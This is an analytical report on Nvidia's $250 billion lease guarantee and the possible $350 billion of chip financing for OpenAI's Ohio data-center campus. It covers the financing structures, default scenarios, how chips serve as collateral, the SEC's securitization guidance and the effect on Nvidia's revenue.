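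One of the deals lets Nvidia buy shares at a 10 percent discount to the IPO price. Since the private placement is at the full price, the discount presumably applies to the prepaid shares. In that case, Nvidia's $1.5 billion would buy shares worth about $1.67 billion at the IPO price, a paper gain of roughly $167 million.

The filing describes Nvidia as "expected to become a holder" of a special class of shares in connection with the offering, whereas TechRepublic reported that it already had an equity stake. Because the IPO has been delayed, Nvidia may not receive the shares until 2027.

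## How do the guarantee and the chip financing fit together?

The lease guarantee supports the buildings at PORTS-Pike and their power supply. The chip financing would help OpenAI buy the equipment that goes inside. The two arrangements involve different creditors and assets with very different lifespans, but OpenAI needs both the buildings and the chips, and if it stopped paying for one, it would probably stop paying for the other at the same time.

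| | Lease guarantee | Chip financing |
|---|---|---|
| What it supports | Buildings, power supply and grid connection | Chips, servers and networking equipment |
| Who could claim money | SB Energy, whose lenders would benefit indirectly | Whoever finances the chips |
| How long the asset lasts | Decades | A few years |
| When money moves | After a default, most likely no earlier than 2028 | As OpenAI buys each batch of chips, probably from about 2028 |
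| Position in early December 2026 | Signed, for about half the campus | No announced agreement |

Burke (2026) writes in *NVIDIA's Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI's Ohio Data Center*, an analysis for the research firm Futurum, that lenders are used to valuing land, buildings and grid connections over 30 years. Burke expects the site to outlast five or more generations of chips, which over a 20-year lease means four years or less per generation. SB Energy's lenders can wait a long time for their money, but a chip lender would want most of its money back before the next generation arrives.

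### Why the two amounts do not make $600 billion

Some of the July coverage listed the amounts together. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) described a $250 billion backstop "plus" $350 billion in chip financing. The list is accurate, but the wording could lead readers to add the two numbers.

Park (2026), in *Nvidia's $600 Billion Exposure to OpenAI Is the Compute Landlord Thesis*, added the guarantee and the chip financing together and wrote that Nvidia's total exposure to OpenAI "now sits at" about $600 billion. Park also included Nvidia's existing $30 billion investment in OpenAI, so the parts add up to $630 billion. Nvidia had committed only the $30 billion, and the rest was still under negotiation, as Park acknowledged later in the article.

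The guarantee is a contingent liability, a debt that arises only if a specified event happens, and it relates to 20 years of lease obligations. The $350 billion relates to a chip purchase. Even if Nvidia had agreed to everything, the two amounts together would not have been an investment. eWEEK gave much the same reason for keeping them separate. Similarly, a furniture maker that guaranteed $300,000 of a customer's office rent and sold the customer $100,000 of desks on credit would not have invested $400,000 in the customer.

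Adding the two figures would make some sense only if Nvidia had guaranteed the full $250 billion and also lent OpenAI the full $350 billion. The total of $600 billion would then be an upper limit on Nvidia's losses. But Nvidia could hardly lose that much, because the full amounts would not be outstanding at once, and the buildings and used chips would be worth something.

Nvidia also uses $600 billion as its rough estimate of the computing equipment OpenAI could take from it through 2030, at all sites. That estimate is unrelated to the sum above.

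### How they fit into a project costing over $500 billion

SB Energy's roughly $157 billion of spending on the campus and the $350 billion of chips together account for the reported project cost of more than $500 billion. The $250 billion guarantee is not an additional cost, because it covers rent that pays for the buildings already included in SB Energy's spending.

A guarantee on rent can easily exceed what the buildings cost, because the rent also has to cover interest. If SB Energy borrowed the whole $157 billion at 5 percent and repaid it in equal amounts over 20 years, it would pay about $12.6 billion a year, or $252 billion in all. *OpenAI Seeks $250 Billion NVIDIA Guarantee For Ohio Data Center* (Lilly, 2026) sets the guarantee beside a $500 billion build-out, but that doesn't necessarily mean Nvidia would cover half the construction cost.

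That total is very close to the July guarantee, but this may be a coincidence, because the interest rate is invented and the rent must also cover SB Energy's other costs and its profit. If customers' payments are proportional to capacity, about $390 billion of the $430 billion they have promised SB Energy comes from Ohio, so even the July guarantee would have covered only part of what OpenAI will owe.

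Burke's estimate of the campus's cost is somewhat lower, at $400 billion to $480 billion. It is based on the $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave as the cost of a complete AI data center. Burke attributes about a quarter of that to land, power and the building shell, and most of the rest to Nvidia's equipment, at $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. For 8 gigawatts, the equipment would cost $280 billion to $376 billion, a range that includes the Journal's $350 billion. All of these inputs came from Nvidia, so the estimate is more a check on the arithmetic than independent evidence.

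### What each side needs from the other

OpenAI owes rent once a building is ready, even if it has no chips for it. But an empty building produces no computing to sell, so OpenAI would have to pay the rent from other revenue or from investors' money. It could do that for a while, but is unlikely to manage it for 20 years. SB Energy and its lenders therefore depend on OpenAI's ability to buy chips, even though they are not paying for the chips themselves.

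The chips depend even more on the buildings. Without power and cooling, they earn nothing and still lose value. The promised $430 billion is about $2.4 billion a year for each IT gigawatt, so a finished gigawatt with no chips would cost OpenAI roughly $200 million a month in rent. The chips for one gigawatt would cost about $44 billion at the Journal's figure. If they lost their value evenly over four years, a gigawatt of chips with no building would lose about $900 million a month.

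These numbers are rough, but the difference is large enough to matter. OpenAI and a chip lender both have good reason to wait until a building is nearly ready, OpenAI to accept the chips and the lender to release the money. Delays to the power plants or transmission lines would therefore delay the chip financing too.

The guarantee may also depend directly on the chip orders. In November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said that OpenAI's project gets the guarantee only once financing, land, power and the procurement of computing equipment are under way (Technopolis News, *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply*, 2026). If that is a term of the contract, SB Energy can't fully count on Nvidia's credit until OpenAI has begun to arrange its chip purchases.

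Nvidia's August quarterly report ties each guarantee to the start of its lease, not to chip orders. Kress may have been explaining how Nvidia generally chooses and times its support. The filing is the better guide to what Nvidia owes, but SB Energy's lenders would still want to know how OpenAI will pay for its chips.

### Exclusive supply ties the guarantee to chip orders

Nvidia's earlier, much smaller guarantees for other companies came with warrants, which are rights to buy shares. When the Ohio deal was announced, State of AI wrote that it was unclear what Nvidia was getting in return. Nvidia answered nine days later in its quarterly report: "In exchange for the guarantees, the site will exclusively host NVIDIA AI infrastructure". The exclusivity has limited exceptions, which Nvidia did not describe.

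Burke thinks Nvidia is using the whole deal to buy exclusivity. OpenAI has been spreading its orders among suppliers, with 6 gigawatts of chips due from AMD and roughly 10 gigawatts of custom chips it is designing with Broadcom. The Ohio campus is the largest single site in OpenAI's plans, and the guarantee keeps both rivals out of it. In this view, Nvidia won the site by offering credit support as well as chips, and no other chipmaker has offered such support on this scale.

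OpenAI will be under pressure to buy Nvidia's chips because it will be paying rent on space that it can fill only with Nvidia's products. Exclusivity alone does not oblige it to buy a particular number of chips or to buy them by a particular date. Exclusivity also limits OpenAI's financing choices. If AMD or Broadcom offered easier credit, OpenAI could use it at other sites but, apart from the exceptions, not in Ohio.

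It is less clear whether Nvidia is assured of supplying the chips for the second half of the campus. Burke writes that all 8 gigawatts of IT capacity will run on Nvidia chips for the life of the lease, and Nvidia's press release names the company as exclusive provider for the campus without limiting this to the first 4.25 gigawatts. But Nvidia's explanatory post puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment, rising to about 16 if Nvidia extends its support in Ohio. That increase is about the size of the second half, so Nvidia apparently does not count on selling those chips unless it also guarantees the remaining leases. If it declined and a rival chipmaker guaranteed them instead, the rival would presumably want its own chips used there.

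### If OpenAI stopped paying

The lease and any chip loan would be separate contracts, and a company short of cash can sometimes keep up one payment while missing another. OpenAI would gain little by paying only one in Ohio, because it needs both the buildings and the chips to use either. If it became insolvent, it would probably default on both.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that this happens to one group of buildings with a guaranteed minimum value of $20 billion, and that OpenAI still owes $24 billion on the chips inside. In a strong market, a new tenant takes over the buildings on similar terms and buys the chips for $24 billion, so nobody loses anything. In a weak market, SB Energy recovers only $12 billion from the buildings and the chips sell for $8 billion, leaving shortfalls of $8 billion on the buildings and $16 billion on the chips.

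Nvidia's loss would depend on its part in the chip loan:

| Nvidia's part in the chip loan | Loss in a strong market | Loss in a weak market |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $8 billion |
| Covers the first $6 billion of lenders' losses | $0 | $14 billion |
| Lent the whole amount | $0 | $24 billion |

These losses are calculated before subtracting anything Nvidia recovers from OpenAI. They also exclude lost sales of the next generation of chips, which OpenAI would no longer be buying.

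The two shortfalls are linked, because weak demand for AI computing would reduce the value of both the buildings and the chips. If each had a 20 percent chance of being hard to place, and the two chances were unrelated, both would be hard to place only 4 percent of the time. Because they are linked, the real chance could be much closer to 20 percent. Weak demand is also one of the more likely reasons for OpenAI to default.

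The creditors' interests might also conflict. Chips lose value quickly, so a chip lender would want to sell them soon, perhaps to a buyer who would move them elsewhere. SB Energy would probably find a tenant more easily if working equipment stayed in place. Even if Nvidia had no part in the chip loan, it would have reason to keep the chips in the buildings, because a higher price for the buildings would reduce its payment under the guarantee.

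### Could another tenant take over?

Nvidia argues that another tenant would want the site and its equipment after a default. Many companies already write software for CUDA, the platform developers use to program Nvidia's chips, so a new tenant could run its own work on the installed systems without starting again. Nvidia therefore describes its equipment as "fungible", meaning that one customer's capacity can serve another.

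Some evidence suggests that Nvidia could find another tenant. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all approached the Commerce Secretary about the Ohio site before OpenAI leased it. Nvidia has also committed about $20 billion to data center leases elsewhere, most of which run for about 15 years. It expects to pass these leases to other companies, so it evidently believes that it can find tenants. But the leases had not begun when Nvidia reported them, so they are not yet evidence that it can.

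State of AI accepts that each step of Nvidia's argument is plausible but doubts that the argument would hold if OpenAI stopped paying rent. Nvidia would be looking for a new tenant just after the best-known AI lab had defaulted, when lenders might be pulling back from the whole industry. Nobody has had to re-let a purpose-built AI campus of several gigawatts before, so there is no comparable deal to base a price on.

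Nvidia's argument is strong if OpenAI defaulted because it lost its customers to Anthropic or Google, since those companies would need more computing capacity and could find a powered site in Ohio very attractive. The argument is weak if customers were spending less on AI in general, because OpenAI's rivals would then have spare capacity of their own.

If OpenAI left, Nvidia could look for several smaller tenants, because its guarantees cover nine data centers with separate leases. That would be easier than finding a single tenant for all 4.25 gigawatts, as State of AI imagines. The new tenants would still have to want Nvidia's chips if the exclusivity survived OpenAI's departure. That could rule out a company such as Google, which designs its own chips, for at least some uses.

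### How the August deal changed the July plan

In July, Nvidia was reportedly considering support for both the buildings and the chips across the whole campus. It has since backed about half of the buildings but has not announced any financing for the chips.

Nvidia's later disclosures make it unlikely that the company has guaranteed a large amount of chip loans so far. International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) reported in November that Nvidia's maximum exposure under all its guarantees had risen by $9.5 billion in a quarter, to $118 billion. The Ohio leases account for $105 billion of that, and the remaining $13 billion is far too little to cover a guarantee of anything close to $350 billion in chip loans. The total would not include money that Nvidia lent directly.

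If the $350 billion is spread evenly over the campus, OpenAI needs about $186 billion of chips for the buildings that Nvidia has backed and about $164 billion for the rest, where it also still needs a guarantor for the leases. Nvidia has more reason to help finance the first $186 billion than it had in July. If those buildings opened and OpenAI could not afford to fill them with chips, Nvidia would lose the sales and be more likely to have to pay under its guarantee.

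## How could $350 billion of chips be paid for?

Neither Nvidia nor OpenAI has disclosed how OpenAI would pay for the Ohio chips. OpenAI is unlikely to have enough cash to buy them outright, so somebody else would have to put up the money and wait for OpenAI to pay it back. There are five plausible ways to do this, and how much Nvidia could lose varies widely among them.

| Form | Who owns the chips | Who provides the money | What Nvidia risks |
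|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pays Nvidia in instalments | OpenAI | Nvidia | The unpaid part of the price |
| Nvidia leases the chips to OpenAI | Nvidia | Nvidia, perhaps by borrowing | Unpaid rent and a fall in the chips' value |
| A separate company buys the chips and rents them to OpenAI | That company | Outside lenders and investors | Nothing directly, unless it invests or promises support |
| Outsiders lend and Nvidia guarantees the loans | OpenAI or a separate company | Banks, funds and bond investors | Up to the amount it guarantees |
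| Nvidia buys OpenAI shares and OpenAI spends the cash on chips | OpenAI | Nvidia | Its whole investment |

A purchase this large would probably combine several of these, since even for the industry as a whole "no single financing source can meet this demand", according to *How Data Center ABS and CMBS Fit in a Broader Financing Ecosystem* (Callahan, 2026).

### How each form would work

Selling on credit is the simplest kind of **vendor financing**, in which a seller lends a customer the money to buy its product or backs the customer's loan. OpenAI would own the chips from delivery and owe Nvidia the price. Nvidia already sells on credit, but only for short periods. Customers normally pay soon after delivery, but Nvidia said in its August quarterly report that it has given some investment-grade customers between 90 days and a year to pay. Tunguz (2026), an investor who writes about technology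 companies, wrote that Nvidia's average collection time had risen from 45 to 60 days and that customers owed it $63 billion.

In Ohio, Nvidia would have to stretch those terms to perhaps five years, for a customer with no investment-grade rating. It would also need to borrow heavily, because it would be paying its suppliers years before OpenAI had finished paying for the chips. At the end of July, Nvidia held about $55 billion in cash equivalents and marketable debt securities, and it had committed to buy $279 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, nearly all of it by early 2029.

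Under a lease, Nvidia would own the chips and OpenAI would pay rent. If the lease ended while the chips still worked, Nvidia would have to find another user or sell them, and it would lose money if they had become obsolete. If OpenAI instead bought the chips in instalments, it would owe the full price however much value they lost. OpenAI and Nvidia discussed the best-documented plan of this kind in 2025 but apparently never completed it.

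A **special-purpose vehicle** is a company set up to own one set of assets and carry the debt on them, separate from its sponsors. It would buy the chips from Nvidia, using some money from shareholders and borrowing the rest, then rent them to OpenAI and use the rent to repay the lenders. If OpenAI defaulted, the lenders could take the chips but would usually have no claim on the sponsors' other property. This form suits Nvidia best because it gets the full price on delivery. In August 2026, Nvidia announced plans for financing of this kind.

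Nvidia could also persuade others to lend by guaranteeing the loans, which would give it a contingent liability, as the lease guarantee does. It has given smaller guarantees on data center leases for several AI cloud companies, with a maximum exposure of $3.5 billion. That exposure falls as the companies pay their rent over five to seven years, and they have put $712 million in escrow to cover part of any loss. But those guarantees are for land, power and building shells, and Nvidia does not appear to have announced a full guarantee on a loan for chips.

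Finally, Nvidia could buy shares in OpenAI, which could spend the cash on chips. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, but that would cover less than a tenth of the cost of the Ohio chips. OpenAI's executives have called selling shares the most expensive way to fund data centers, according to CNBC's *Nvidia's investment in OpenAI will be in cash* (2025).

### The $100 billion plan of 2025

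Nvidia and OpenAI have tried to design a similar deal before. Their September 2025 letter of intent linked up to $100 billion of Nvidia investment to 10 gigawatts of new systems, but the companies had not yet agreed on a contract. They hoped to settle the details within weeks, and OpenAI expected to deploy the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026 (OpenAI, 2025).

The plan combined an equity investment with a lease. CNBC's sources said OpenAI would lease the chips for up to five years instead of buying them, which would leave Nvidia with more of the risk. The first $10 billion of Nvidia's money would help OpenAI deploy its first gigawatt. Siegler (2025) quotes a news report that described a purchase rather than a lease, in which Nvidia would receive non-voting shares for its investment and OpenAI could use the cash to buy Nvidia's chips.

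At Nvidia's estimate of $35 billion in chips per gigawatt, a five-year lease on one gigawatt of chips would have cost OpenAI at least $7 billion a year, before interest. Nvidia's first $10 billion would have covered less than a year and a half of that rent. After that, OpenAI would have had to pay from revenue or find more money, including from later stages of Nvidia's investment.

In December, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told an investor conference that "we still haven't completed a definitive agreement" with OpenAI, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal 'still' isn't signed*. OpenAI was then getting its Nvidia chips through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, but Kress said it wanted to deal with Nvidia directly.

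In early 2026, Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that talks on the plan had broken down after some people inside Nvidia raised concerns. On February 1, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told reporters that the $100 billion "was never a commitment" and that Nvidia would invest "one step at a time", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn't 'a Commitment,' Nvidia's Huang Says* (2026).

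eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026) reported that the companies had dropped the framework in favor of a $30 billion share purchase. A week later, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) confirmed the investment, which was part of a $110 billion funding round. It also announced that OpenAI would use 5 gigawatts of capacity on Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, 3 for running models and 2 for training them. The announcement did not make Nvidia's money depend on gigawatts deployed or mention a chip lease.

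The Ohio talks began only months after Nvidia backed away from a similar plan. That makes Nvidia less likely to agree to own or finance $350 billion of chips by itself, though it has remained willing to support OpenAI in more limited ways.

### Why chips are weak collateral for long loans

Collateral protects a lender well if it loses value more slowly than the borrower repays the debt. Since OpenAI may want to replace its chips after about four years, a chip loan has to be short, which makes the annual payments large.

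Chips can also lose value while they still work. A data center has a limited power supply, so its operator wants the chips that do the most computing per watt. An old chip may be worth little if a new one could earn much more with the same electricity. Nvidia shortened its release cycle from two years to one in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The SEC staff agreed data centre securitisation sits outside Dodd-Frank risk retention*. Burke points out that only Nvidia controls the schedule on which the chips lose value. A lender's risk in 2028 would depend partly on the products Nvidia planned to release in 2030.

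Nvidia has acknowledged some of this risk. Roytburg cites a late-2025 filing in which the company warned that faster releases could reduce demand for its current chips. The company also said that earlier booms, such as cryptocurrency mining, had ended with secondhand chips flooding the market. The investor Michael Burry has argued that chipmakers exaggerate how long their products stay useful. Huang has replied that six-year-old chips are still running at full pace.

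Recent rental prices support Huang. Nvidia reports that the price of renting an H100, a chip from 2022, on a one-year contract rose from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to about $2.35 in March 2026. The median price without a long contract rose from roughly $2.00 to $2.70 between October and June. Customers are still signing multi-year contracts for the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. A five-year loan against new chips doesn't look reckless when the rental price of a four-year-old chip can rise by more than a third within months.

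But Nvidia published these figures to persuade investors that its chips are good collateral, and they cover a period of strong demand. They begin when the H100 was about three years old, so they leave out any earlier fall in its price. They are also rents, but a lender that seized the chips might need to sell them quickly. The newer B200 rents for about $5.30 to $7.05 an hour, at least twice as much as an H100. Customers are renting both while chips are scarce, but in a weaker market they could drop the H100 first.

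Nvidia expects the first 4.25 gigawatts of the Ohio campus to hold about 1.5 million of its chips. A lender that had to sell even a fifth of them would put 300,000 used chips on the market, and could well get much less for them than current rents suggest.

### Nvidia's $500 billion financing platforms

On August 10, 2026, two weeks after the first reports of the Ohio chip financing, Nvidia (2026) announced a plan to bring outside money into chip purchases. Its partners are BlackRock, Apollo, Blackstone, Brookfield, KKR and Goldman Sachs, and together they aim to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure "over time". They had signed memorandums of understanding, which state their intent, but had not yet completed final agreements.

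*Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment* (Brush, King and Gillespie, 2026) described the likely structure, citing a person familiar with the plans. Special-purpose vehicles would borrow up to tens of billions of dollars at a time against computing equipment and lease it to Nvidia's customers. They would raise the money through private offerings and bonds. If a customer dropped out, a vehicle could lease the equipment to another customer. The person expected the first deals within months.

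Each financial firm will decide for itself which projects to fund, based on the customer's finances, demand for the customer's computing and the equipment's likely later value, and then ask Nvidia for an allocation, according to Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026). Axios expects much of the money to come from securitization, which means selling many investors bonds backed by the income from an asset. Insurers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds would then carry much of the risk.

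Nvidia supplies the equipment and, in some cases, may support its residual value for "up to 25% of an opportunity". This support resembles the lease guarantee but covers equipment. Nvidia has not said whether it would absorb the first losses, up to a quarter of the original value, or pay a quarter of whatever the lenders lost.

Suppose $10 billion of chips are bought entirely with a five-year loan at 8 percent, and the customer stops paying after two years. The lenders then sell the chips.

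| | Chips lose a third of their value each year | Chips lose half of their value each year |
|---|---|---|
| Debt remaining | $6.45 billion | $6.45 billion |
| Sale price | $4.44 billion | $2.50 billion |
| Shortfall | $2.01 billion | $3.95 billion |
| Nvidia's payment if it takes the first $2.5 billion of losses | $2.01 billion | $2.50 billion |
| Nvidia's payment if it takes a quarter of the loss | $0.50 billion | $0.99 billion |

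If Nvidia took the first losses, the lenders would be fully covered in the slower decline and $1.45 billion short in the faster one. Nvidia would also have a stake in the resale value of its old chips, because it would owe more if one of its new products made them obsolete. However, the profit on the new product could easily outweigh that cost.

The $500 billion is a target, and executives told Bloomberg that many deals already in progress would count toward it. Huang said that all of the capital would come from third parties, and Roytburg (2026) described the aim as limiting Nvidia's own risk. However, Nvidia has invested in some of the companies that finance AI infrastructure. Its August quarterly report shows $3.3 billion of such investments, and KKR named it as a founding investor in one of KKR's infrastructure businesses.

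Semafor's *Nvidia partners with lenders to finance AI infrastructure* (2026) interpreted the platforms as a sign of a limit to how much Nvidia will finance alone. That fits what Nvidia did in 2026. It dropped the $100 billion plan for OpenAI, then brought in outside lenders for chips, and a week later signed a lease guarantee for only half of the Ohio campus.

### Could the platforms pay for the Ohio chips?

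The six firms could in principle finance the chips, because leading AI labs are among the intended customers. But $350 billion would be 70 percent of the $500 billion target, which Nvidia has stressed is not "a commitment to a single customer". The firms would also be taking an enormous risk on one company with no investment-grade rating.

The first stage would be easier to finance. At the Journal's figure, the 800 megawatts due in 2028 would need about $35 billion of chips. That is within the "tens of billions" that one vehicle might borrow, and it matches the $35 billion that Apollo and Blackstone were reported in June to be financing for Anthropic. If Nvidia supported 25 percent of the chips' value, it could lose up to $8.75 billion on this stage, or up to $87.5 billion if it did the same for all $350 billion of chips.

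Brush and colleagues mentioned the Ohio chip talks in their account of the platforms, citing people familiar with the situation, so Bloomberg may have had its own sources for the talks in addition to the Journal's. But the article did not connect the talks to the platforms, and Burke listed the use of platform debt at PORTS-Pike as something to watch for. No such deal appears to have become public by early December.

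A special-purpose vehicle with partial support from Nvidia still seems the most likely arrangement, at least for the first stage. Nvidia would be paid on delivery, its losses would be limited, and it has already recruited the lenders. OpenAI has until about 2028 to arrange it.

### What the SEC guidance changes

In July 2026, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission made it easier to finance some data centers with bonds. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, a company that sponsors asset-backed securities must generally keep at least 5 percent of the credit risk. Lawmakers wanted sponsors to share the losses from bad loans they sold to investors.

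The law firm Latham & Watkins asked the staff on July 23 whether the rule applied to certain data center securitizations, and six days later the staff agreed that it did not. Their answer depends on the legal definition of an asset-backed security, which must be backed by a "self-liquidating" financial asset, one that turns into cash within a limited time. A mortgage qualifies because it ends when the borrower repays it, whereas a data center still exists after its owner has repaid the bonds and may have gained value.

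According to *SEC Exempts Data-Center Bonds From Key Securitization Rules* (Trapanick and Carpenter, 2026), the guidance also frees these deals from some disclosure requirements. Fortune linked the guidance to Nvidia's platforms and wrote that it would make raising outside capital easier for the company. That may be true for buildings, but it's doubtful for chips, because Latham's letter listed buildings, power systems, cooling and land but not chips, as The Next Web noted. The staff's reply has no legal force, and they warned that different facts could lead to a different conclusion.

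The argument that data center securitizations fall outside the Exchange Act's rules for asset-backed securities does not fit chips well. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Clears Path for Data Center Securitizations Outside Exchange Act ABS Treatment* warns that a deal may need a different analysis if the debt lasts about as long as the assets' useful lives, or longer. A five-year bond backed by chips could easily have that problem. Dechert, another law firm, adds that the rules are more likely to apply when the income comes mainly from long leases that need little management. A vehicle that only collected fixed rent from OpenAI would probably fit that description.

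A vehicle would have a better case if it rented chips to many customers, moved them between sites and resold them. Seward & Kissel suggests that fleets of aircraft or shipping containers may qualify on similar grounds. Seth Messner, a lawyer at Katten, was also open to the possibility. He told CNBC that if Nvidia's partners planned to securitize its computing equipment, the plan "sounds very similar to what Latham was describing" (republished in Katten, 2026).

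The rule probably won't decide whether anyone finances the Ohio chips. Keeping 5 percent of the risk on a $35 billion deal would tie up about $1.75 billion. Data center securitizations already limit borrowing to 70 percent of a property's appraised value, so the owners have a much larger stake than the rule requires. Lenders would probably insist that chip owners hold a similar stake, whatever the SEC's position.

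### What the repayments might look like

If OpenAI borrowed the full $350 billion at once and repaid it in five equal annual payments, it would pay about $87.7 billion a year at 8 percent interest and about $82.0 billion at 5.5 percent. The lower rate would save it about $28 billion over the five years.

Neither rate comes from the reported talks. Nvidia's five-year bonds from June 2026 cost it about 4.6 percent a year, and OpenAI would presumably pay considerably more on its own credit. Nvidia's support could lower that rate, but the price of the chips matters far more than the interest, because even an interest-free five-year loan would cost OpenAI $70 billion a year.

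These payments would be more than four times OpenAI's rent in Ohio, which comes to roughly $20 billion a year if its share of SB Energy's promised revenue is spread evenly over 20 years. If lenders wanted their money back in four years because they expected the chips to age quickly, the annual payment at 8 percent would rise to about $105.7 billion.

A lease could cost less each year. If the owner expected to sell the chips for a fifth of their original price after five years, it could charge about $75.7 billion a year and still earn 8 percent. But the owner would earn less if the chips sold for less, so it would probably charge extra for that risk or ask Nvidia to guarantee the resale value.

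OpenAI would buy the chips in stages, because the buildings will open between 2028 and 2032. In the next example, OpenAI buys five batches of $70 billion, one at the end of each year from 2028 to 2032, and pays for each over the following five years.

| Year | Batches in repayment | Annual payment at 8% | Annual payment at 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 1 | $17.5 billion | $16.4 billion |
| 2030 | 2 | $35.1 billion | $32.8 billion |
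| 2031 | 3 | $52.6 billion | $49.2 billion |
| 2032 | 4 | $70.1 billion | $65.6 billion |
| 2033 | 5 | $87.7 billion | $82.0 billion |
| 2034 | 4 | $70.1 billion | $65.6 billion |

At 8 percent interest, OpenAI's debt would peak at about $221 billion. Lenders could stop after any batch of chips if OpenAI's revenue fell short or the power plants were late, which would protect them but leave OpenAI renting buildings it could not fill. Felix Wang of Hedgeye Risk Management, an investment research firm, told Bloomberg that Nvidia's financing platforms make future chip demand more sensitive to credit conditions. Buying the chips in stages would expose the purchase to those conditions every year.

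The payments would fall after 2033 only if OpenAI stopped buying chips. By then the first batch would be five years old and probably due for an upgrade. If OpenAI replaced each batch at the same price as soon as it paid off the old one, it would keep paying about $87.7 billion a year at 8 percent interest.

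## What would the Ohio chips mean for Nvidia's sales?

Based on Nvidia's own estimates, filling PORTS-Pike with chips once would bring the company roughly $280 billion to $375 billion over about five years. The Journal's figure of $350 billion would average $70 billion a year, about a tenth of what Nvidia expects to sell in its next fiscal year. The chips would cost Nvidia less than a third of their price to make, so if it lent OpenAI the money to buy them, much of the money at risk would be Nvidia's profit on the sale.

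### Revenue and chips per gigawatt

Nvidia expects each generation of equipment in the first 4.25 IT gigawatts to contain about 1.5 million graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the AI computing. That is about 353,000 GPUs per IT gigawatt. Revenue of $150 billion to $200 billion per generation works out to $35 billion to $47 billion per IT gigawatt. At those rates, all 8 gigawatts would hold about 2.8 million GPUs and bring in $282 billion to $376 billion. The Journal's $350 billion, or $43.75 billion per gigawatt, is in the upper half of that range.

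Dividing the revenue by the number of GPUs gives $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, which is more than the price of a GPU alone because the revenue also covers central processors, networking equipment and software. Outsiders can't easily check the per-GPU figure because Nvidia gave neither the number shipped nor the average price when it began shipping its latest system, Vera Rubin, as Blackwood (2026) noted in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*.

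The 2025 partnership involved 5 million chips for $350 billion, or $70,000 each. At 10 gigawatts, that would have been about 500,000 chips per gigawatt. The Ohio estimate has about 30 percent fewer chips per gigawatt, but each brings in much more revenue. Some of the change may come from how Nvidia counts chips, since one GPU package can hold several pieces of silicon. Revenue per gigawatt has changed less than the number of chips, so it is the better basis for an estimate.

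Nvidia's $600 billion estimate for all of OpenAI's sites, spread over about 16 gigawatts, gives a lower figure of $37.5 billion per gigawatt, or $300 billion for the 8 gigawatts in Ohio. The 16 gigawatts include systems that OpenAI is installing before 2028, which may be cheaper than the ones it will put in Ohio.

The $600 billion, however, runs only through 2030, while OpenAI expects construction in Ohio to continue until 2032. If the last 3.75 gigawatts open after 2030, the $600 billion would cover only about 12 gigawatts, or roughly $49 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia may have rounded generously or assumed a faster schedule. Either way, its estimates support a total in the low to middle hundreds of billions of dollars, but aren't precise enough to confirm $350 billion.

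### How large is $350 billion for Nvidia?

How large the Ohio chips would be relative to Nvidia's sales depends on the period used for comparison, because Nvidia is growing so fast. Its revenue was $215.9 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended on January 25, 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). It then had revenue of $115.8 billion in the single quarter that ended on October 25. Nvidia expects $130 billion, plus or minus 3 percent, in the following quarter, according to *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026).

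| Period | Nvidia's revenue | $350 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | $215.9 billion | 162% |
| 12 months to July 26, 2026 | $303.0 billion | 116% |
| 12 months to October 25, 2026 | $361.8 billion | 97% |
| Fiscal 2027, using the $130 billion forecast | $423.7 billion | 83% |
| Fiscal 2028, as forecast in August | about $700 billion | 50% |

When the Journal published its article in July, the Ohio chips would have cost more than Nvidia's total sales over the previous year. Three months later, they would have cost slightly less than its sales over the most recent year.

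The $130 billion forecast covers a 14-week quarter instead of the usual 13, which makes Nvidia's growth look faster than it is. Revenue per week would rise by about 4 percent, compared with 12 percent for the quarter.

Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* derives the fiscal 2028 figure from Nvidia's August forecast of 70 percent growth. Nvidia raised its target by tens of billions of dollars in November, according to Oreskovic. Fiscal 2028 ends in January 2028, probably before OpenAI needs any chips in Ohio, so the figure is only a guide to Nvidia's size when the purchases begin.

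### Sales over the construction schedule

Nvidia would probably deliver the chips for each building shortly before that building opened. The table starts with the 800 megawatts due in 2028, then divides the rest of the first 4.25 gigawatts evenly between 2029 and 2030, and the last 3.75 gigawatts evenly between 2031 and 2032. The final column compares each year's sales at the Journal's price with $700 billion of total revenue.

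| Year | New IT gigawatts | Sales at Nvidia's range | Sales at the Journal's price | Share of $700 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.8 | $28–38 billion | $35 billion | 5% |
| 2029 | 1.725 | $61–81 billion | $75 billion | 11% |
| 2030 | 1.725 | $61–81 billion | $75 billion | 11% |
| 2031 | 1.875 | $66–88 billion | $82 billion | 12% |
| 2032 | 1.875 | $66–88 billion | $82 billion | 12% |

Even in the busiest years, Ohio would account for a smaller share of Nvidia's revenue than its largest buyers do now. In the first half of fiscal 2027, three direct customers accounted for 16, 15 and 13 percent of revenue, according to Nvidia's August quarterly report. Some of these may be server makers that build systems for other companies. OpenAI matters more to Nvidia than the table shows, because it also buys Nvidia's equipment for other sites. Nvidia's $600 billion would come to $120 billion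 a year if spread evenly over 2026 to 2030.

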